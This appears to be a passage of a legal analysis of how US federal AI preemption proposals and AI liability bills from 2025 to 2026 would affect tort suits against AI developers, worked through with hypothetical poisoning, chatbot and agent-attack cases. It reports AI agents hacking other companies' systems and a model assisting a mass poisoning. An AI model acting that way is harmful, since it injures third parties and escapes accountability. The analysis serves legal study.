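Congress has not overridden state tort claims over AI, but since May 2025 its members, the White House and one developer have proposed overriding some state AI laws. The broadest proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, might have blocked many tort suits. The later proposals are narrower, and most would leave ordinary claims for negligence and defective design in place. It is less clear whether they would also preserve claims that a developer should have warned someone.

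### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The version a House committee approved would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed a slightly different version on 22 May. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covered any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that that version exempted state laws imposing criminal penalties.

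Neither operative clause mentioned tort. Opponents argued in *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee memo, that "regulating" AI includes common-law and product liability claims, and gave Megan Garcia's suit as an example of what was at stake. The memo is unsigned, but the committee's Democrats presumably wrote it, since the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a moratorium. But Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, expected common-law remedies and the law on defective products to survive.

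The phrase "law or regulation" favoured plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court held in *Sprietsma* that the same words did not cover common-law duties. But the committee's list of exceptions favoured defendants. One exception covered laws that did not impose any "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability" or similar requirement on AI. A generally applicable law could impose such a requirement only if it did so "in the same manner" on other systems with "comparable functions". Congress would hardly need to exempt some rules on civil liability if the moratorium covered none of them. Plaintiffs could have replied that the exception concerned only liability created by statute.

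If the moratorium had been in force when the parents of the 16-year-old sued, they would have argued that negligence law treats every product the same way. The developer would have asked them to name a system without AI that discusses a teenager's feelings with him for months. A court might have accepted a scripted computer game as comparable. The memo therefore goes too far in concluding that, because AI usually replaces a person and not another system, the exception saved no claims.

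The committee also joined this exception to three others with the word "and", so a developer could have argued that a state law had to satisfy all four. No tort claim could have done so, because one of the four covered only laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI.

Frazier and Thierer also relied on the presumption against preemption, but acknowledged that its role in interpreting express preemption clauses was disputed. The presumption would have helped plaintiffs little, because the Supreme Court stopped applying it to those clauses in 2016. Plaintiffs would still have had the better argument overall under *Sprietsma*, but they might have had to litigate preemption for years before a jury heard any evidence.

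In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version that did mention common law. Its exemption, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, covered generally applicable laws, of which it listed several examples, and "a body of common law that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI systems. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that plaintiffs in thousands of pending suits against social media companies would have to prove that their claims did not unduly burden the companies.

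Supporters thought the moratorium would leave common-law claims alone. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* counted court-based remedies among the general laws that the moratorium exempted. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the condition about burdens applied to every exempted law, but that an inherently general body of law was unlikely to fail it. A developer facing a multibillion-dollar verdict would have argued that the burden on it was disproportionate. No court had to decide the question, because the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill a few days later.

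### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with an executive order that, as quoted in the National Law Review, called state AI laws "onerous" and "excessive" and promised a "minimally burdensome national standard". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation. The order cannot bar a tort claim, because no statute gives the president that power. The task force would also find little to challenge in a negligence suit between private parties.

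The legislative proposal followed on 20 March 2026, in a four-page framework that asks Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" but would let states keep enforcing laws of general applicability. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* interprets this to mean that traditional negligence and product liability law would survive unless a state amended it to single out AI.

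"Undue burden" comes from constitutional cases about state laws that obstruct interstate commerce, in which courts weigh the burden on commerce against the law's local benefits. Just Security points out that the framework does not call for that weighing, so a court might consider only how much a law costs AI companies. If Congress used the phrase in a bill without clearly exempting tort law, developers could argue that a large enough damages award was an undue burden.

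For victims of misuse, a more important recommendation in the framework is to stop states from penalising developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The mass poisoning and the Florida State University shooting both involve such conduct. Just Security argues that the provision would override the long-standing rule that manufacturers are liable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely.

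The families of the 60 people who died could argue that compensation for a death is not a penalty in the usual legal sense, although punitive damages are. They could also argue that they are suing the developer for its own carelessness in releasing a model with weak safeguards, not for the poisoner's crime. A court could accept both arguments, but Congress could easily rule out both by writing "hold liable" where the framework refers to penalising. The recommendation would not affect the other two test cases, in which no third party used the model to commit a crime.

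The framework's protection for general laws also depends on courts' willingness to apply those laws to AI. Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislators that existing law already covers AI, then telling judges that a chatbot is not a product and that its developer owes users no duty. If courts accepted that defence, a clause preserving product liability law would not help the plaintiffs.

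### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, presenting it as a single federal framework for governing AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill's preemption clause, section 121, would bar states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The clause would not "abridge or alter" common-law remedies, and it would also spare general laws and rules about what happens after a model's release. The clause would expire after three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section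 Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*).

The draft protects tort suits more clearly than any other House text. It overrides a "law or regulation", which may not include common-law duties, and it expressly exempts common-law remedies. A plaintiff would still have to answer an implied preemption argument under *Geier*, but the draft's main federal duties concern safety documents, incident reports and audits, and a developer could comply with all of them while also taking more care.

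The exemption matters because the draft defines development very broadly. The definition, quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), runs from choosing training objectives to deciding whether a model meets the developer's own safety thresholds for release. The families' whole case in the mass poisoning concerns such decisions. Without the exemption, they would have to rely entirely on arguing that a general duty of care does not "specifically" regulate development.

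Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that courts would read "specifically regulating" narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a law about training AI models by presenting it as a law about selling them. Bullock is unsure whether the draft would override state laws on children's chatbots, since operators may have to change how they train a model to comply.

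Whether a victim's claim survived could therefore depend on whether it arose under common law or a state statute. In the Gemini suit, section 121 would not affect the parents' common-law claims but might bar their claim under California's companion chatbot law, even if both demanded the same safeguard. During those three years, a state legislature that wanted to help people injured by AI might do better to leave the matter to the state's judges than to pass a statute.

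### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

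- **Disclosure.** Telling a state, the public or any "other person" how the developer manages catastrophic risks, how a model performed in tests for them, or what the model can do, where that information bears on such risks.
- **Auditing.** Having outsiders assess or certify the developer's work on catastrophic risks.
- **Incident reporting.** Telling a government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

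The bill would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". States could also protect minors from AI, regulate the businesses that deploy it, and set rules for their own agencies. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the clause as aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

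Most tort claims fall outside the three areas, because a family that sues over a defective design or a careless release isn't asking for disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The claim by the parents of the 16-year-old would be even less likely to be preempted, because the bill expressly lets states protect children from AI content that promotes self-harm.

But the bill does not mention common law, though the same sponsors' draft had expressly protected it seven weeks earlier. Ball's 2025 model statute and a Senate draft by Blackburn both name common law among the general laws they would preserve. Section 6 of the FRONTIER Act is headed "Cumulative obligations", and readers may mistake it for a savings clause because the one in SB 53 also uses the word "cumulative". Section 6 only requires the largest developers to meet the duties of smaller ones as well.

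Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that the clause may reach beyond catastrophes to state laws that protect patients and consumers. There is some support for this in the text, since the reporting area covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation", with no minimum number of victims. The clause also protects everyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small to have duties under the bill. The group also objects that the preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the federal system of outside assessment would take years to build.

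In California, the patients injured in the hospital attack could argue that the developer missed SB 53's 24-hour deadline for alerting the authorities. They would lose that argument under the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the deadline with its own. A developer would have 24 hours to report to a law enforcement agency any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The patients could try to use the federal deadline as evidence of negligence, if their state's courts accept federal statutes for that purpose.

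They could also argue, without relying on any statute, that the developer should have telephoned the hospital. This duty would fall outside the reporting area if the hospital were private, because a private hospital is not a government body. But a county hospital is a government body, so the developer could argue that the bill bars the claim. The sponsors probably did not intend that difference.

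### A failure-to-warn claim after the mass poisoning

Suppose the developer's tests had shown before release that its model would explain how to contaminate food with a poison that hospitals rarely look for. The families claim that the developer should have warned hospitals. Doctors would then have recognised the poison sooner and saved some of the 60 people who died.

The developer would reply that this claim concerns only disclosure. The families say it should have told an "other person" the results of tests for a catastrophic risk, which almost repeats the bill's definition of the first area. Under *Riegel*, the word "requirement" includes common-law duties unless the statute indicates otherwise. The obligation would also be new, since no court has required an AI developer to send its test results to hospitals. If the families answered that everyone has a duty to warn of danger, the developer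 would cite *Durnell*, in which the Supreme Court refused to compare legal duties at too high a level of generality. The developer would also argue that this bill omits the protection for common-law remedies that was in the sponsors' earlier draft.

The families' best answer is the exemption for general laws. It protects generally applicable "laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements", repeating the nouns in the preemption clause. If "other requirement" includes a tort duty in the preemption clause, it should include one in the exemption. The duty to warn of a hidden danger applies to makers of ladders, paint and medicines, and does not target AI developers. The statute in *Riegel* contained no exemption like this one. In *Altria*, the Court looked at the state's legal rule, not the facts to which the plaintiffs applied it. The families could add that their state's duty to warn is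 much older than AI, so the obligation is not new.

The families have the stronger argument. The sponsors' summary also supports them, although judges who focus on statutory text may give it little weight. The change from the June draft is weak evidence for the developer. That draft would have overridden every state law specifically regulating development, and the sponsors may have thought that a clause limited to three areas did not need the same protection.

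Still, in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) found no case that settles what "generally applicable" means for AI, and expects courts to disagree. The exemption could also weaken as tort law develops. If a state's highest court ruled for the families and held that AI developers must tell hospitals about poisons their models can help people use, the next developer to face such a claim would argue that this rule targets AI developers and is therefore not generally applicable.

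The developer's defence to the negligence claim could undermine its preemption defence. Under the bill, a weapon-related risk is catastrophic only if the model's assistance "is not publicly available". Against the negligence claim, the developer would want to argue that the poisoner could have learned everything from a library, much as OpenAI describes ChatGPT's output in the Florida litigation as factual information. But if the tests revealed only public information, their results did not concern a catastrophic risk, and the preemption defence fails. Lawyers may argue the two defences in the alternative, but a jury or judge would notice the tension.

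Even if the claim survived section 9, the developer could argue that it conflicts with the rest of the bill. The bill would require developers to publish the results of their tests for catastrophic risks with each new model, but would let them redact details to protect public safety. The developer would say that Congress deliberately let developers keep dangerous information private, and would cite *Geier*. The families would answer that permission to omit details from a public report does not forbid a confidential warning to hospitals. That answer seems right, because a confidential warning would also protect public safety.

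### Whether an outside assessment could defeat a design claim

The families also claim that the developer should have designed stronger safeguards. Section 9 does not cover this claim, so the developer would have to argue implied preemption, and its best argument would rest on the bill's system of independent verification organisations.

The system covers only "very large" frontier developers, those that earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Each would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

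Suppose an organisation concluded in March that the developer's model met this standard, and the poisoning happened in May. The developer would argue that Congress had chosen to have experts balance benefits against risks under federal supervision. A jury that found the same safeguards unreasonable would upset that balance, which is the kind of conflict the Court found in *Geier*.

However, the bill's standard differs from the test for negligence in tort law. The bill compares a model's total benefits with its total catastrophic risk, whereas negligence depends on whether one more precaution was justified. Judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the resulting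 loss.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $200 billion. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it passes the bill's test easily. Now suppose a $50 million filter would halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected loss by $1 billion. Because that reduction is twenty times the filter's cost, leaving the filter out is negligent under Hand's formula, but the model passes the bill's test with or without it.

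The developer could therefore add the filter without federal permission and satisfy both federal law and its tort duty, like the manufacturer in *Wyeth*. The assessment also looks more like the light review in *Lohr* than the approvals in *Riegel* and *Durnell*, because a private organisation carries it out and the bill does not make a favourable report a condition of release. The bill itself does not penalise a developer for rejecting the organisation's recommendations, although it lets the Commerce Department write rules about when corrective action is mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the bill for leaving the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer. That weakness would help plaintiffs, because a developer could not easily blame Congress for its own decision.

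Section 5 further weakens the developer's argument because it gives verification organisations, but not developers, immunity from suits over catastrophes. Congress would have had little reason to grant that immunity if it thought the organisations' reports already protected everyone.

The defence could become stronger if the government made more specific decisions. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk and describe what the developer must do before releasing it again. If the Secretary required one filter after considering and rejecting another, a family that later sued over the lack of the rejected filter would face a much harder case, because a federal official would already have judged that safeguard.

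### Suing the organisation that assessed the model

The families might also want to sue the verification organisation, which had missed the weak safeguards. Under ordinary tort law, they would first have to persuade a court that the organisation owed a duty to people other than the developer it was working for. Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would bar nearly every such claim, whatever state law provides.

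A licensed verification organisation would be immune from all claims for losses "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed. The sponsors presumably included this immunity because few small organisations would accept the work if one mistake could lead hundreds of families to sue. The June draft would also have given verification organisations immunity, and the sponsors' summary of that draft mentions no exception.

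The FRONTIER Act has one exception, a new federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The definition of willful misconduct comes from a 2005 statute that protects companies supplying vaccines and medicines in public health emergencies, and it requires more than recklessness. The organisation must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

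The bill then makes the claim harder to win. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the misconduct occurred and that it caused the injury. An organisation that followed the bill and the Commerce Department's regulations, guidelines and recommendations cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct, whatever else it did. Only a federal court can hear the case. Where the bill leaves a question open, the court applies the law of the state where the misconduct happened, even if the deaths occurred in another state.

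The plaintiff also cannot demand documents or question witnesses until the organisation has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any request to dismiss. This may be the most serious obstacle, because evidence of what the assessors intended would usually be in their own files.

Suppose the assessors skipped the tests for food poisoning to finish sooner. They would have been careless and perhaps reckless, but the families would lose because the assessors had no wrongful purpose. If the developer had bribed the assessors to hide failed tests, the families could win, provided they learned of the bribe early enough to describe it in their complaint. They might discover the bribe by suing the developer first, because the restriction on gathering evidence applies only to suits against the organisation. Neither people who recovered after mild symptoms nor a food company that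 lost its business could use the exception.

The immunity might also reduce what the families recover from the developer. In some states, a jury can assign part of the blame to someone the plaintiff cannot sue, and the defendant then pays only its own share. If a jury there held the verification organisation 30 per cent responsible, the families might not recover that 30 per cent of their damages.

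However, the immunity might not apply to the hospital attack. It covers only losses from a catastrophic risk that materialised, and the attack injured three people, well short of the bill's threshold of more than 50. The three patients could therefore sue a careless assessor for negligence, but if an attack killed 60 people, their families could not.

### The Senate's duty of care

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September that Senators John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach, a bill with a federal duty of care. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

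The effect of a federal duty of care on victims' claims would depend on who could enforce it and whether the bill displaced state law. If the bill let injured people sue, or preserved their common-law claims, the families in the mass poisoning could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the bill barred state "requirements" that differed from it, the developer could argue under *Riegel* that the families' claim was preempted.

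*Sprietsma* suggests that a federal power to block models would probably not displace tort law if the government merely chose not to block a model. But if the statute required a federal finding that each model's safeguards were adequate before release, and also contained a suitable preemption clause, the developer could invoke *Durnell*. A Senate bill could therefore be stricter than the FRONTIER Act before a disaster but leave victims with less legal recourse afterwards.

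### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act covers the same three areas.

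Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that ambiguous wording would favour the states. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his statement. Cimino also said that the draft's catastrophe threshold, which comes from California law, would not absolve companies of liability for harms below or above it. If the final wording matched his description, the families' failure-to-warn claim would be safer than under the FRONTIER Act.

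In a tort case, a court can award damages and can also issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that Anthropic's draft bill would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to a provision that seemed to cover judicial decrees that "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model". The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure is exclusive only for federal officials, so the Act does not stop a state court from granting an injunction.

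This provision would not affect the three test cases, because the plaintiffs want money. It could defeat much of the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco, which asks a court to halt development. According to thezvi, eight states have likewise asked for an order barring OpenAI from further testing of its advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's draft, people could still claim damages after a catastrophe, but a state court could not halt a model to prevent one. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language and said the company wanted states to keep an important role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

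### A FRONTIER Act that sets only a minimum

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. The bill would then set a national minimum that states could exceed.

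That would remove most of the developer's argument about the failure-to-warn claim. A tort duty to send hospitals a warning that federal law does not require is more stringent than federal law, so the clause would not preempt it. The developer could still argue that the duty conflicted with Congress's aims, but it would be hard to show that Congress objected to this duty when it had invited stricter state rules.

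A federal minimum could even threaten some state laws that protect developers. If a state gave certified companies a safe harbour for careless disclosure, a plaintiff might argue that the law was less stringent than the federal minimum and ask a court to disregard it. The argument's success would depend on how the rewritten bill defined stringency and whether a liability rule counted as an AI law.

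### The texts compared

| Text | What it would override | What it would save | Likely effect on tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (May 2025) | Any "law or regulation" that regulates AI | General laws applied "in the same manner" to comparable systems | Disputed; developers could have challenged most claims |
| Blackburn–Cruz version (June 2025) | State AI regulation, for five years | "A body of common law" that imposes no "undue or disproportionate burden" | Most claims survive, but large awards invite challenges |
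| Executive order (December 2025) | Nothing by its own force | Not applicable | None |
| White House framework (March 2026) | "State AI laws that impose undue burdens"; penalties for a "third party's unlawful conduct" | Laws of general applicability | Most claims survive; claims over criminal misuse are at risk |
| Great American AI Act, section 121 (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Common-law remedies; general laws; rules on deployment and use | Common-law claims survive; some statutory claims may not |
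| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" imposing "new substantive obligations" on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting | General laws that do not "target" AI developers; protection of minors | Design and negligent-release claims survive; failure-to-warn claims probably do; nearly all catastrophe claims against verification organisations end |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (September 2026) | State AI laws; no published text | Unknown | Depends on who can enforce the duty and whether the bill saves common law |
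| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | State rules in the FRONTIER Act's three areas; state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Common-law liability, according to Anthropic | Damages claims survive; some injunctions do not |
| Reported FRONTIER Act rewrite (November 2026) | Only less stringent state AI laws | Stricter state laws | Tort claims very probably survive |

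## Statutes that create or widen liability

Some legislators want to make AI developers easier to sue. Their bills would give injured people a claim under a statute, with its own rules about what they must prove and when they can sue. Such a statute displaces common law outright if it makes the new claim the only one available. It can also displace common law gradually if the statutory claim is easier to win, because lawyers will build their cases on that claim and judges will have fewer chances to develop the common-law rules. Most of the American proposals leave common-law claims in force, so gradual displacement is more likely.

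### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. U.S. Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced it in September 2025. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and that the same should be true of AI.

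The bill treats every AI system as a product, so a developer could no longer escape the federal claim by arguing that its chatbot is a service. The definition has no threshold for computing power and covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. A plaintiff could win on any of four grounds:

- **Careless design.** The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- **Careless warnings.** The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
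- **A broken promise.** The system did not live up to an express warranty.
- **A dangerous defect.** The system was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in foreseeable ways.

On each ground, the plaintiff must also prove that the failure was a proximate cause of the harm. The first two grounds resemble negligence. The fourth is strict liability, so a developer that took "all possible care" could still lose.

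Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that the bill borrows from a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, has endorsed it. The bill's text reflects these mixed influences and is less generous to plaintiffs than its sponsors suggest in their speeches.

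A plaintiff claiming careless design must identify a reasonable alternative design, as state law typically requires, and prove that the system was not reasonably safe without it. She does not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", as a chatbot built to encourage self-harm plausibly would be.

The bill requires the plaintiff to show a safer alternative design only under the first ground, so a plaintiff who cannot show one would sue under the fourth. The developer would object that this makes the requirement pointless, and some judges would agree, although the bill's wording favours the plaintiff.

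The bill also lets a court infer a defect in a case about careless design without proof of exactly what went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. This could help people injured by AI, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did.

The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system, so a developer could not defend itself just by saying that it never designed its agent to hack. But the definition begins with "intended or known" characteristics, and a developer would argue that it did not know of a behaviour that nobody expected.

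The bill's test is whether the system was defective at the time of sale or distribution, but UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that AI systems can change after release. Courts would also have to decide whether each update to a chatbot counts as a new distribution.

Under the bill, a system that breaks an applicable product safety statute or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks that rule addresses. Compliance is not a safe harbour, since a system that complies may still be defective.

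### Deployers and misusers under the bill

A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system or offers it to others. The bill would make deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A court would have to dismiss any other deployer on request, provided the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be held liable in its place for defects the deployer did not cause, with a right to seek reimbursement.

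The definition includes people who use AI for their own purposes, so the man in the mass poisoning would be a deployer. His misuse would make him liable alongside the developer, but he has no money. When both are liable, the bill provides that each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets victims collect full damages from whichever wrongdoer can pay, but "portion" suggests that each pays only a share.

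If the families' damages come to $300 million and a jury attributes 80 per cent of the harm to the poisoner, the families could collect the full amount from the developer on the first reading, but only $60 million on the second. They could add a state claim in the hope of a better rule, but many states also divide damages by fault.

### Who could sue, when, and what would happen to state law

The bill would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals (or their legal representatives) and classes of individuals sue in federal court and recover damages for financial, reputational and emotional harm as well as physical injury. It also allows attorney's fees, which American courts do not ordinarily award in tort cases, but does not mention punitive damages. Developers and deployers could not enforce contract terms that waived a person's rights, ruled out a court or unreasonably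 limited liability.

A plaintiff would have four years to sue from the date she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. California normally allows two years for a personal injury claim. The federal period would not run while the plaintiff was under 18.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to every suit filed after its enactment, even if the injury came earlier. If Congress passed it in 2027, someone who discovered an injury and its cause in January 2025 could sue under it until January 2029. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Congress can generally apply a civil statute to past events if it does so clearly. Developers would probably still argue that it is unfair to hold them liable under a rule that did not exist when they acted. That argument is weakest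 for grounds of liability that require carelessness, since negligence law already imposed a similar duty.

The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and lets states enact or enforce stronger protections in line with its principles. Common-law rules that favour plaintiffs would probably survive. California, for example, could keep its consumer-expectations test, which doesn't require plaintiffs to prove that an alternative design existed.

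The AI LEAD Act would weaken state laws that protect developers. If Ohio passed its safe harbour for verified products, a developer might use it to defeat a claim under Ohio law, but a state cannot bar a federal claim. An injured person in Ohio could still sue under the federal Act, which would restore much of the liability that the safe harbour had removed.

Elsewhere, plaintiffs would probably bring federal and state claims together, using the federal claim for attorney's fees and the longer deadline, and the state claim for punitive damages. Federal judges would then decide many of the cases that determine what counts as a defective AI system, and state judges would feel some pressure to follow them.

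### The gap in the law on AI agents

When the AI LEAD Act was introduced, Congress was worried mainly about teenagers' use of chatbots. After AI agents from OpenAI attacked other companies' systems in 2026, legislators turned their attention to people harmed by AI they had never used.

If an employee wrongs someone while doing his job, his employer often has to pay, even if the employer supervised him carefully. The law has no equivalent for AI agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore cannot blame its AI agent, but a victim suing in tort usually still has to show that a company or a person was careless.

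Hacking laws are hard to use against AI developers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives victims a civil claim if they lose at least $5,000, but the intruder must have acted intentionally. A developer can argue that it lacked intent if its agent broke into a network without its knowledge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing OpenAI under California's hacking statute, and Dickinson Wright expects that statute to raise the same difficulty.

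Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, concludes that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning applies to agents whose developers and users took reasonable care, since negligence law still offers a remedy if one of them was careless. Speakers at a congressional panel expected more trouble where several parties had modified an open-source model or where nobody had intended the harmful act (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

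### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed to close this gap with the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.

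For the patients in the hospital attack, this would remove the hardest part of a negligence case. They would not have to show which safeguard a careful developer would have added, or find internal messages proving that the developer knew of the danger. They would still have to show that the agent caused their injuries. The developer would be responsible, whereas otherwise the developer and its business customer might each blame the other.

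A rule this strong needs a limit, because agents can also harm people lawfully. For example, an agent that finds its user a cheaper supplier costs the old supplier money. Congress could limit the rule to acts that would be torts or crimes if a human committed them, which is the gap Weil describes. The CLAIM Act's effect also depends on whether it covers purely financial losses and how it treats existing common-law claims, and the press accounts do not make either point clear.

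### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a narrower bill on 1 October 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

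Developers would face a stricter rule. They would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This standard is close to negligence, although MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he previewed the legislation. The bill would also let the U.S. and state attorneys general sue to block hacking offences.

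Hawley's own example was an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room. In that case, the bill might help the hospital more than its patients. The existing hacking statute defines loss to include the cost of restoring data and revenue lost while a system is down. If the new bill gave victims the same civil claim against developers, the hospital could seek most of its $40 million without having to overcome the economic loss rule. The statute's definitions fit patients' physical injuries much less well, but patients could instead cite a violation as evidence of negligence.

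The same part of the existing statute forbids civil suits for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software. A developer would argue that this covers leaving out a reasonable safeguard. Congress would have to repeal or override the sentence for the new civil claim to work.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who negotiated the five-year moratorium with Cruz in 2025, published a very different proposal, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March 2026. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that includes a duty of care for developers.

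Its liability title closely resembles the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and plaintiffs would not need to show an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". Deployers that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would count as developers.

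The draft adds a separate duty of care for chatbots, but treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. Private individuals cannot sue under that act, so the parents of the 16-year-old would have to rely on the liability title or on state law.

Blackburn presented the draft as a national standard, and it would override certain state AI rules. But it would also allow stronger state protections, and its savings clause preserves generally applicable law, including common law. A tort plaintiff would probably keep every existing claim and gain a federal one. Barnes & Thornburg warn clients not to assume they can drop their state AI compliance programmes.

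### Two California statutes

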